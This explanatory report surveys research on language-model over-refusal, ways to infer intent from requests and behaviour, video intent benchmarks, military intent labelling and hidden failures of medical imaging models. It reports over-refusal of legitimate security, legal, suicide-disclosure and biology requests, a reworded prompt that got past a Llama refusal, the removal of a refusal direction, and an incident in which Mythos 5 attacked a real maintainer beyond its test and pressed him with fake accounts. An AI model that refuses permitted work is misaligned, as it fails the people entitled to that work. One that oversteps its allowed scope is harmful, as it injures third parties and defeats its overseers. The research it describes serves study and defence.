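In a second analysis in the same study, Campbell and colleagues tried to predict refusals from a numerical representation of each request's whole text. These predictions scored 0.83, where guessing scores 0.5. Predictions from the keywords and statements of authorisation alone scored only 0.57. The models seem to have responded to how closely a whole request resembled a harmful one, which would be harder to fix than reliance on a list of forbidden words.

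The study's method of counting refusals has a similar weakness. A program searched the models' replies for phrases such as "I'm unable to", but also for "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful reply about malware may well tell the student that a file is potentially malicious, and the program would have counted that as a refusal. The study's refusal rate for malware analysis is therefore probably too high.

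Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The program had marked 50% of them as refusals, but the researchers judged only 35% to be refusals. The reported agreement suggests that about 35 of the 100 marked replies were not refusals and that the program missed about 5 real ones. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their rates are upper bounds. But the program marked only 12% of all replies, so the checked sample seems to have contained a far higher share of apparent refusals than the full set. If the same error rates held in the full set, the missed refusals would roughly cancel out the false ones, and the overall rate could be about right even though many replies were misclassified.

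A larger limitation is that the study included no attackers. The models refused many legitimate users, but the study cannot show whether they would have refused criminals more often.

### Stating a good reason

Students who said they were on the defending team, or mentioned the competition, got more refusals than those who did not. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may mark a request as sensitive. It may also resemble a *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, because people who write jailbreaks often claim to be security researchers.

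To test this, the researchers used a language model to remove the statements of authorisation while keeping the technical request. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than a comparison of different requests, but the paper describes rewriting requests that models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, the rate could not have risen, and the models might also have answered some of the original requests on a second try.

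One student asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, to train a team for a competition. Llama refused, but it explained how to build the same program when the request was reworded to say it was for a "cybersecurity challenge". Some caution was reasonable because the program is an attack tool, but the small change in wording did not make it safer.

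Models refused 50% of requests that had both a keyword and a statement of authorisation. This is the most striking figure but has the weakest support, because the published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests.

In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (October 2026), Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues tested the effect more directly for legal work. They gave four small models 1,000 harmless questions on subjects such as violence and crime, with and without a claim of authority. The models were small enough to run on a law office's own computer, which keeps case files confidential. According to the paper, opening with "I'm a defense lawyer" or a claim to work for a national supreme court raised refusals by 2 to 20 times in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. Qwen 3 hardly refused anything either way.

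The study also tested 1,652 paragraphs from real Swiss criminal judgments. Mentioning the supreme court in the prompt raised Llama's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0% in English, but only from 25.6% to 28.5% in German. Gemma refused almost nothing in any language. The effect therefore depends heavily on the model, the language and the task. The study did not test a prefix naming an unrelated job, such as gardener, so its results cannot separate the effect of claiming authority from the effect of mentioning courts and lawyers.

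### How safety training makes wording stand in for intent

Developers commonly teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with refusals. These pairs don't identify which feature of a request makes it harmful. If most harmful examples contain violent or criminal language, the model can learn to refuse requests that contain that language and still do well on its training data.

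In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in three small models by training them on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also rose above 20%. For example, "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" resembles a question about killing people.

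Their explanation uses a measure of similarity, K. Training a model to refuse request x changes its probability P of refusing another request x′ roughly in proportion to that similarity:

ΔP(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is large when the two requests depend on the model's internal settings in similar ways, so that an adjustment made for one also affects the other. Lu and colleagues found that K stayed high throughout training between harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. Training the model to refuse the harmful requests therefore also trained it to refuse the harmless ones. To fix this, they add a training stage that separates the two groups before the model learns to refuse.

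A similar problem affects people who tell a chatbot that they are thinking about suicide. Most are expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on social media posts disclosing suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the collection, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9% to 19%. GPT-4o-mini's highest rate was 7%, and the others refused very few.

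Goel and colleagues also identified a "refusal direction" in some of the models, a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. They found it by subtracting the average representation of harmless requests from that of harmful ones, using no examples about suicide. When they removed it from Phi-4-mini and Llama, refusals of suicidal disclosures almost disappeared. The same mechanism had apparently produced refusals both to people in distress and to people asking for help with a crime.

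Removing the refusal direction made the models answer more often, but in five of six comparisons it also increased the share of replies with at least one problem, such as ignoring the person's distress or giving false information. Telling the models what a post was about had mixed effects. On posts from a Reddit forum, this cut Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2%, but the share of its replies with a problem rose from 55.5% to 71.8%.

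Instructions written with clinicians worked much better. They covered how to acknowledge the person, check for immediate danger and point to support. They significantly reduced problems in 22 of 24 comparisons, and also reduced refusals in the models that had refused most. A language model graded the replies, so the study does not show whether any of this would help a real person. It does suggest that a label can be of little use to a model without instructions for acting on it.

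A wrongful refusal may also imply that the user did something wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 200 harmful requests and found that most models usually justified their refusals on ethical grounds, which puts the blame on the user. If models refuse harmless requests in the same way, they could lecture a student about the ethics of hacking when the student is trying to keep an intruder out of a network.

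### How newer models do

The standard test for over-refusal grew out of XSTest, a 2023 collection of 250 handwritten prompts that look dangerous but are safe. Later tests extended the idea, including one in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) with 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, some of them closely matched. One safe prompt asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and its unsafe partner replaces the lights with a person. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the safe prompts and Llama-3.3 refused 5.4%, but they also failed to refuse nearly a fifth of the unsafe ones.

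Newer models rarely fail the original test, XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a group of recent models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of prompts on XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless prompts. Good results on XSTest are therefore weak evidence that a model will answer a network defender's legitimate requests.

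A refusal may come from a separate classifier, a program some companies use to screen requests and block those that look dangerous. On another hard set of harmless prompts, such a classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused a further 6.2%. Retraining Opus 5 to recognise good intentions would not have prevented the classifier's blocks, which made up nearly three-quarters of these failures.

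Classifiers also interfere with technical work. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models can simulate an environment in text. Claude Fable 5 refused 80% of its items and Claude Opus 5 refused 64%. Their successors, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, each refused about 41%. Over 99% of these refusals carried a notice about restricted cybersecurity content. Even at the newer models' refusal rate, a network defender could hardly rely on them.

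The same problem occurs in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign research prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro refused less than 1% of the whole test in its basic form. But that test also includes prompts not classed as benign, so their low rates do not show that they can tell the two kinds apart.

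Even the order of the options in a prompt can affect whether a model refuses. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) asked models to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In one task, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the certain outcome came first. The choice was the same in both cases, so the difference cannot reflect the user's intent.

### Anyone can claim to be authorised

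The best defence of these refusals is that a model often cannot tell who is asking. A criminal can type "I'm on the blue team" as easily as a student can. If attackers copy the messages defenders send, the model sees the same text from both groups, a problem known as perceptual aliasing, and training cannot teach it to tell them apart by the text alone.

A claim to be authorised can even be evidence against the person making it. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask how an exploit works, and 10 of them are attackers. If 30% of the defenders and 60% of the attackers say they are authorised, then 297 defenders and 6 attackers make the claim. Attackers are about 2% of the people making it, compared with 1% of everyone who asked. It would be sensible for a model to become more cautious after hearing the claim, though a rise from 1% to 2% would seldom justify refusing everyone.

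Neither the cybersecurity study nor the legal one measured how often real attackers make such claims. The defence also does not justify every refusal. A model can explain how to make a computer's settings more secure without verifying who is asking, because the answer would be of little use to an attacker.

### Three ways to answer without knowing who is asking

A model can treat each reply as a policy for everyone who might send the same message, and weigh the benefit to honest senders against the harm the others could do. If 990 of 1,000 senders are defenders, 10 are attackers, and a full answer is worth 1 unit to each defender, then answering everyone does more good than refusing everyone as long as each attacker who gets the answer causes less than 99 units of harm.

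This reasoning fits many everyday cases. A thief could use an explanation of how locks work, but so could thousands of tenants and hobbyists, and the thief could easily find it elsewhere. However, the model has to guess both the mix of senders and the harm, and attackers may change the mix by moving to whichever model answers them.

OpenAI's "safe completions" give the model more choices than answering fully or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 to judge whether its own reply would be safe, instead of mainly judging the user. The paper begins with a failure of an earlier OpenAI model, o3, which answered a technical question about igniting a firework composition from a distance but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

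During training, a reply earns a reward r = h × s, where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.2 would earn 0.18, while a more general one with h = 0.5 and s = 1 would earn 0.5. The model therefore learns to give general help when details would be dangerous. If a user openly says he wants to blow up a building, OpenAI's policy still calls for the model to refuse, even if he asks for information the policy would otherwise allow.

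OpenAI tested training on safe completions using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. It compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The version trained on safe completions was safer when a request had both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe as the other on clearly benign or malicious requests. The company also reports that this version's replies were more helpful.

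But this method does not distinguish defenders from attackers, and some defenders need the details. When GPT-5 received the firework question, it withheld the figures and referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data. That is a good reply to a stranger but would frustrate a licensed professional.

*Verified access* supplies the missing information from outside the conversation. A company checks who a customer is, then gives approved customers a less restricted model. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic offers the model by invitation for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers in the generally available Fable 5.

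The table applies these approaches to the 1,000 senders. A full answer is again worth 1 to a defender, but now causes 150 units of harm for each attacker who gets it. A general answer is worth 0.6 to a defender and causes 20 units of harm per attacker. All the figures are invented.

| Policy | Benefit to defenders | Harm by attackers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
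| Full answer to everyone | 990 | 1,500 | −510 |
| General answer to everyone | 594 | 200 | 394 |
| Full answer to 300 verified defenders, general answer to the rest | 714 | 200 | 514 |
| The same, but one attacker also passes verification | 714 | 330 | 384 |

Verification gives the best result here, but a single attacker who passes verification would cancel the gain. If a full answer caused only 50 units of harm per attacker, answering everyone fully would be better than giving everyone a general reply. It therefore seems sensible to answer ordinary security questions fully, give general help with more dangerous ones, and keep the most dangerous details for verified users.

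Many defenders, including students and people who run networks for small charities, would struggle to get an invitation from an AI company. A competition could solve this for its own teams, because the organisers know who is taking part and could vouch for them until the event ends. But verification only establishes who someone is, and an approved user or the model itself may still do harm.

### A model that stated the distinction and attacked anyway

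In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Mythos 5's hacking ability by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off and AISI had deliberately given it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

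Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as simulated parts of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes replays that tested whether better information would have stopped the model. The researchers took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, which indicated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. In some runs the model then continued the task, with another program simulating the results of its actions so that nobody could be harmed. In others, the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the test.

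With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test. But its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. The researchers counted both preparing an attack and carrying one out as continuing.

The replay shows that a model can state a distinction and not act on it. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but this may be partly because it showed more awareness that it might be in a test.

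A direct order changed Mythos 5's behavior more than the facts about the maintainer did. When the researchers kept all 16 clarifications and added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in 3 of 25 runs.

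## Inferring intent from behaviour: methods and video tests

A network defender and a criminal can send a chatbot the same question, but people with different goals usually end up acting differently, so someone who watches them for long enough can often work out what they are trying to do. Researchers have developed two ways for software to infer intent. It can calculate how well each possible goal would explain a person's actions, or learn from videos in which annotators have described what someone intended. Both methods have trouble early on, when a helper and an attacker may still be doing the same thing.

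### Working back from actions to goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, suggested that people understand one another by assuming that others act rationally to reach their goals, then reasoning backwards from what they do. The same researchers called this *inverse planning* in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), because ordinary planning runs the other way, from a goal to the actions that would achieve it. The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

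P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, which is how likely the goal was before the person did anything. It often comes from a base rate. P(actions | goal) is how likely someone with that goal would be to act this way. The software multiplies the two for each goal on its list, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Suppose a motorcyclist lies injured with his leg trapped under his bike, and a man runs towards him holding a crowbar. The man may want to lever the bike off him or to attack him. The table uses invented figures. Its last two columns give the probability that the man is an attacker. The first assumes an ordinary street, with a prior of 5%, and the second assumes the two men have been fighting, with a prior of 50%.

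| What the man does | Chance that a helper would do it | Chance that an attacker would do it | Attacker, starting from 5% | Attacker, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs to the motorcyclist | 90% | 90% | 5% | 50% |
| Then raises the bar above him | 1% | 60% | 76% | 98% |
| Or wedges the bar under the bike | 80% | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |

The running doesn't change the probability of an attack, because a helper and an attacker are equally likely to run. The observer would still be left with the prior even if a sharper camera measured his speed more precisely. His use of the bar is much better evidence. On the ordinary street, the probability that he is an attacker and raises the bar is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, and the probability that he is a helper and raises it is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. If he raises it, the probability of an attack is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.0395, or 76%. An action that no helper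 would take, such as hitting the motorcyclist in the face, would prove that he is an attacker, but too late to prevent the first blow.

The van's failure to stop after the warning shots at Barisha was weak evidence for the same reason. The soldiers had little more than their prior expectation of a threat, which must have been high after the fighting at that junction.

Helping is more complicated to infer because a helper's goal depends on what someone else wants. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to such cases, including one character helping or hindering another's attempt to climb a hill. To classify the man with the crowbar as helping when he levers the bike, software would likewise first have to infer that the motorcyclist wants it off his leg.

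### What the calculation assumes

The software needs a rule for how likely each action is, given a goal. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a common one:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the negative of the cost of reaching the goal after taking that action, so people are more likely to choose lower-cost routes. The number β sets how reliably they do so. If β is zero, they act at random, and an observer can't infer anything about their goals from their actions. If β is very large, they almost never take a longer route than necessary.

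The choice of β can greatly change the result. Suppose a helper heading for the motorcyclist's trapped leg needs two steps if he goes left round the bike and four if he goes right, while an attacker heading for the motorcyclist's head needs four steps going left and two going right. The man goes right. Under the formula, an attacker is e^(2β) times as likely as a helper to go that way. Starting from 5%, the probability that he is an attacker rises to 6% if β is 0.1, 28% if β is 1 and 96% if β is 3. The man's behaviour is the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from the programmer's assumption about how reliably people take the shorter route.

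This rule allows for random slips but not for systematic mistakes. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) went further by modelling people who replan as they go. Its software can infer a person's goal even when they fail or backtrack, and it outperformed earlier methods that did not model replanning. It should therefore be better at inferring the goal of a helper who wedges the bar in the wrong place, gives up and starts again.

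People also act on false beliefs. A bystander who wrongly thinks the petrol is about to catch fire may drag the motorcyclist away by the arms, meaning only to help, and injure him badly. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) deals with this by inferring a person's beliefs and goals together. This is more realistic, but more combinations of belief and goal can then explain the same action, so the software may need to observe the person for longer before it can rule any out.

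The method can also be used to mislead people who rely on it. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) chooses the movements of animated characters so that an observer who infers intent this way will conclude, for example, that one is helping another. An attacker who knew how the software worked could try to choose his own movements in the same way. But keeping up the act would limit what he could do, and he would have to drop it to attack.

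Finally, somebody has to write the list of goals, and it can leave out a distinction just as a label set can. If the man with the crowbar wants to steal the motorcyclist's wallet but the list contains only helping and attacking, the method will still divide 100% of the probability between those two goals.

### Making a goal show sooner

A designer can change the surroundings, rather than the software, so that people with different goals have to act differently sooner. Researchers call this *goal recognition design*. They usually measure it by *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps someone can take before revealing their goal, which the designer tries to reduce. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), which credits the approach to Keren, Gal and Karpas, gives the example of a grid on which an agent can move up four times without showing where it is going.

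A locksmith and a thief both walk ten paces up the drive to a warehouse gate and cut the lock, so they share eleven actions. If the owner puts an intercom three paces from the street, with a sign telling every visitor to call, they share only the first three, provided that the locksmith always stops to call and the thief never does. In practice, the locksmith may miss the sign, and the thief may call and say that the tenant sent him. But that lie can be checked, and the owner has until the thief reaches the lock to do so.

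*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) replaces the usual assumption that people plan perfectly with models of how they actually behave. One model weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt), so a person with a large k cares mainly about immediate rewards. Another uses a neural network trained on human behaviour. If the design worked only for patient visitors who read every sign, the intercom would raise the alarm over locksmiths in a hurry.

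However, goal recognition design also reduces privacy. Many people have good reasons to keep their goals to themselves, and a street laid out to expose a thief early might also let neighbours see who is going to a clinic.

### Tests on everyday video

Cameras record images rather than lists of actions, so researchers also train models to answer questions about intent directly from video. Mago, Mettes and Rudinac (2025) survey this work in *Looking Beyond the Obvious* and note that a model may recognise a crowd gathering without being able to tell whether it is a protest, a celebration or an emergency. One of the older collections they list, "Oops!", contains videos of unintended actions, such as falls, and tests whether a model can tell accidents from deliberate actions. This would help with the woman who knocks over a ladder, but not with two people who both act deliberately.

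*IntentQA* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 16,297 questions about 4,303 videos of daily life. The researchers chose actions that mean different things in different settings. Pointing at a cup at the dinner table may be a request for water, but pointing at one beside a sink full of dirty cups probably means that someone should wash it.

Each question has five answer choices, so guessing would score 20%. People scored 78.5%. The researchers' best model scored 64.8%, using GPT-4 to combine a written description of the video with another model's ratings of the answers. But GPT-4 scored 54.6% from the questions and answer choices alone, so about 35 of the 45 percentage points by which the best model beat guessing could be gained without the video.

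Common sense is enough to answer many of the questions without the video. For example, a child who puts a spoon in his mouth is usually eating. The text-only model in effect relies on this kind of prior, which is often right for ordinary home videos. A gun detector or targeting system that relied on the prior would treat everyone as harmless, and so would miss the threats it was bought to find.

Li and colleagues also made five harder versions of the test, called contrast sets, by replacing one wrong answer with an altered copy of the right one. In the hardest version, they swapped the verb for a similar one, so the choices might include both "put keyboard on his lap" and "perch keyboard on his lap". In relative terms, the human score fell by 3% and the best model's by 8%.

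These sets do expose models that match words loosely, but they are not the kind of contrast pair that matters most here, because the video and the person's intention stay the same. Some of the new wrong answers are also hard to call wrong. In one video, a girl puts her hands on the floor before standing up. The official answer is "support herself", and the model lost the point for choosing "balance herself".

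More recently, *IntentVLM* (Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) trained a small video model on IntentQA's training questions. The model scored 79.9% on the validation set and 85.2% on the final test, above the human score of 78.5%. Training on about 12,000 similar questions may also have taught it which kind of answer the test tends to count as correct, so the result does not show that it understands people better than people do.

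The result also depends on having five answers to choose from, one of which is sure to be correct. A camera at a school gate will not have such a list. When Rahimi and colleagues removed the five answers, their method had to propose several intentions and then pick one. Its answers scored only about 20 out of 100 for word overlap with the official answer. This measure penalises correct answers that use different words, so the score does not mean that the model was right only a fifth of the time, but Rahimi and colleagues acknowledge that it did much worse without the five options.

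Rahimi and colleagues assume that the person in the video is not being deceptive and is not attempting something impossible. That is reasonable for a household robot deciding whether someone wants coffee or tea, but not for a guard deciding whether to let someone through a gate.

### Seeing the scene but missing the point

*Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (Gu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between models and people. It tested 27 models on 8,000 questions about real-world videos, covering how objects move and change as well as what people are trying to do. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 57.3%. Eleven people averaged 90.6%, and the lowest scored 84.8%. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

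The researchers tested whether the models were missing what was on the screen or failing to reason about it. They paired 200 of the questions with simpler ones about something visible in the same frames that a viewer would need to notice first, such as whether a particular object was there. Six of the seven models answered between 70.5% and 86% of the simpler questions correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 percentage points more than on the harder ones. The smallest model did about equally badly on both. For the other six, better object detection alone would leave most of the gap in place.

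Inferring intent does not appear to be these models' main weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.5% on questions about action and intent, well above its overall score, although Gu and colleagues give no human score for that category alone. They also compared 50 pairs of questions about the same videos, some of which paired intent with physical movement, and found no clear difference in difficulty. Of 300 errors they classified, they attributed 29% to losing track of where and when things happened, 24% to taking the wrong viewpoint, and only 7% to linking an action with the wrong goal. The models received only 16 still frames from each video, which may explain some of the errors about time, place and viewpoint.

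A model that loses track of movement will also struggle to infer intent, because the method Baker and colleagues proposed depends on knowing what a person did and in what order. If the software places the crowbar on the wrong side of the motorcyclist, it will misjudge intent even if it reasons well about helpers and attackers.

Gu and colleagues trained a small model on 1,409 examples centred on intent, and its score on intent questions rose from 50.2% to 57.5%. Training it instead on the same number of examples about physical movement raised the score to 54.5%. Both gains are modest, and the researchers ran each version only twice.

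### Recognising harm and acting on it

*HARMVIDEOBENCH* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,379 harmful videos, including violence, bullying and hateful content. Each video has three multiple-choice questions. The first is about what anyone can see or hear, the second is about the message or intent the video itself conveys, and the third requires outside knowledge, such as that a gesture is an insult in one community. The table gives the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 19 models without special training for the test.

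| What the question requires | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing visible or audible evidence | 96.0% | 98.9% |
| Inferring the message or intent within the video | 84.6% | 97.5% |
| Using knowledge from outside the video | 65.8% | 96.2% |

The human scores came from trained annotators who knew the rules of the test, so ordinary viewers might score lower. Every video in the collection is harmful, so the test cannot measure how often a model would find malice in an innocent video. For a school or an army, that mistake may matter as much as the errors the test does measure.

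The gap was widest where the answer lay outside the video. Wu and colleagues tried to narrow it with a method that checks whether a question needs outside context and looks it up only if so. A small model that scored 48.1% on the third kind of question reached 64.8% after ordinary training on the benchmark and 70.1% with this method. The context came from the benchmark's own training examples, so the improvement might be smaller on unfamiliar material.

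Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *V-DEAL* that six video models labelled the main features of harmful videos correctly 91% of the time on average, yet often gave harmful help anyway. Models that described the videos more accurately were not consistently safer. Instructing the models to consider the harmful content before answering nearly eliminated the problem, which suggests that they had the information but it had too little influence on their answers. Mythos 5 had a similar fault when it acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person and carried on.

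### An aircraft's intent from its type and course

Some military software labels intent directly. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, 2026) describes a method that would label another aircraft as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious for a combat pilot. It first estimates the type of aircraft from its speed, height, turning and radar reflection, then checks whether the aircraft is getting closer and pointing towards the pilot's own. The reported accuracy is 88% for type and 93% for intent.

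The rules behind the intent labels are simple enough to set out in full.

| Type of aircraft | Closing in and pointing at the pilot | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter, bomber or air-to-air missile | Hostile | Suspicious |
| Military helicopter or small drone | Hostile or suspicious | Non-hostile |
| Airliner, civilian helicopter or small civilian aircraft | Suspicious | Non-hostile |

The middle row has two answers because the written definitions overlap. A military helicopter that closes in fits both "hostile" and "suspicious", and the paper does not explain which label takes precedence.

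These rules never classify a fighter as non-hostile, even if it is flying home. In one of the paper's examples, a fighter turns away and no longer poses a threat, but stays "suspicious" for the rest of the flight. An airliner is never classified as hostile, even with a hijacker at the controls, but it becomes suspicious if its normal route brings it towards a combat aircraft that its crew may not know is there. Much of the supposed intent comes from the type of aircraft, just as a goal came from the label "vehicle" in the Uber car at Tempe.

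The 93% therefore measures how often the software reproduces the researchers' own rules. Its inputs even include the results of those rules, given as the share of each second during which the other aircraft was closing in or pointing at the pilot. Raising the figure to 100% would add no evidence of what any pilot meant to do.

When new evidence conflicts strongly with what the software has concluded so far, it discards the earlier conclusion and starts again, because a pilot's intent can change. This method scored 93%, as did a version with no memory at all, while a standard method that always combined old and new evidence scored 85%. Memory could hardly help in this test, since the correct label depends only on the aircraft's type and what it is doing at that moment. A real attacker may turn away and come back, still intending to attack throughout the turn.

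Bombers and airliners move alike in the data, so the software can report "bomber or airliner" when the data don't distinguish them. A pilot is better off knowing that the classification is uncertain. But the next step assigns this combined category a medium threat level, the same as a military helicopter, so the software could label an approaching airliner "hostile" because its classification was uncertain. The law of war, by contrast, requires an attacker to treat a person of uncertain status as a civilian.

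All the flights are simulated, and some of their speeds are unrealistic. The airliners fly at no more than 105 metres a second, less than half the usual cruising speed of real airliners, and the civilian helicopters can reach 200 metres a second, far faster than any ordinary helicopter. Bhutia and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model deception or aircraft working together, both of which are common in combat.

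The software could still be useful if it stopped labelling intent. A display that read "probably a fighter, closing, nose towards you" would give the pilot the same evidence. The pilot could then judge intent by combining that evidence with information the software does not record, such as a radio call, a flight plan or the fact that the two countries are not at war.

### Agreement with annotators

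The correct answers in the video tests come from people who watched the videos, not from the people in them, so a model with a perfect score would match every annotator's answers but could still be wrong about what someone intended.

For most everyday actions this hardly matters, because viewers are probably right about why a child picks up a spoon. It matters more when observers share a mistake. A ZeroEyes reviewer mistook a student with a clarinet for a gunman. If a training set had used that reviewer's judgement as the correct answer, a model that repeated the mistake would have been marked correct.

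The tests also leave out many of the hardest cases. Li and colleagues kept a question only if all three annotators who checked it agreed. Gu and colleagues told their annotators to reject questions that had ambiguous intentions or required guesses about private mental states, and Wu and colleagues discarded questions on which reviewers could not agree. These decisions are defensible, since a test needs answers that someone can mark, but they can raise a model's score without improving the model. For example, a model that correctly answers 95% of 800 clear cases and 55% of 200 unclear ones would score 87% on all 1,000, but 95% if the unclear ones were removed.

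Keeping those cases and allowing "unclear" as an answer would be more honest. It would also reward a model for recognising when to wait or ask, which is often the right response to a man running with a crowbar.

Better evidence of intent is sometimes available. A developer can check a forecast that a pedestrian will cross against what she does next, although her behaviour does not necessarily reveal her plan. In a simulation, researchers can give each character a goal, so they know its intent from the start. They can also film volunteers whom they have secretly told to help or rob someone, then test how early a model can tell the helpers from the robbers. The researchers would know what each volunteer was trying to do, but someone who knows that the robbery is pretend may not move like a real robber.

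## Finding and adding the distinctions that labels leave out

Medical imaging is a good place to study what labels leave out, because doctors can often check afterwards what was wrong with a patient, which is easier than checking a stranger's intentions. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The same label covered patients with and without a drain, although a collapsed lung can kill if untreated and is usually harmless once treated.

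The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, who most needed a quick diagnosis. When the model reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't.

The overall score hid this because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test had a drain. Weighting each group by its size gives an overall score of 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. The published score is slightly lower, at 0.87, so the study must have combined the groups somewhat differently. By the same calculation, a model that guessed at random on untreated patients would still score 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.85.

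The model had probably learned to use the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that models for the same task were consistently more confident when an X-ray showed a drain, whether or not the patient had a collapsed lung.

"Pneumothorax" was the right label for each missed patient, so each miss was an ordinary misclassification. The test data did not distinguish patients with a drain from those without one, so the scores could not show how the errors were split between the two groups.

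### Relabelling a sample

The most direct way to find such a gap is to have an expert label a sample of the test data with finer categories, then score the existing model on each one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a model that finds hip fractures. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 6% of the total.

Relabelling takes expert time and finds only the differences that someone thinks to label. The most obvious differences may be the wrong ones to label. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) argues that the attributes hospitals already record, such as age and sex, often reveal only small gaps in a model's performance.

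*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five models on 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, covering seven conditions. It found no reliable difference in performance between the sexes or age groups. But two of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, missed all 432 collapsed lungs, often while describing a healthy lung in fluent detail.

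A hospital worried about collapsed lungs would also have chosen the wrong model if it had gone by overall accuracy. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, at 70%, but found only 38% of the collapsed lungs. Lingshu's overall accuracy was 62%, but it found 67% of them.

Finer categories can also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which one causes the errors. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* addressed this problem for breast X-rays by analysing several categories together. Architectural distortion, a disturbance in the tissue's normal pattern, made a model more likely to miss an abnormality even after the researchers accounted for breast density, race and age.

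### Searching for groups of errors

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues discovered the problem with chest drains when a radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the patients it missed had no drain. Reviewing mistakes this way works without a list of categories made in advance, but it depends on someone spotting the pattern.

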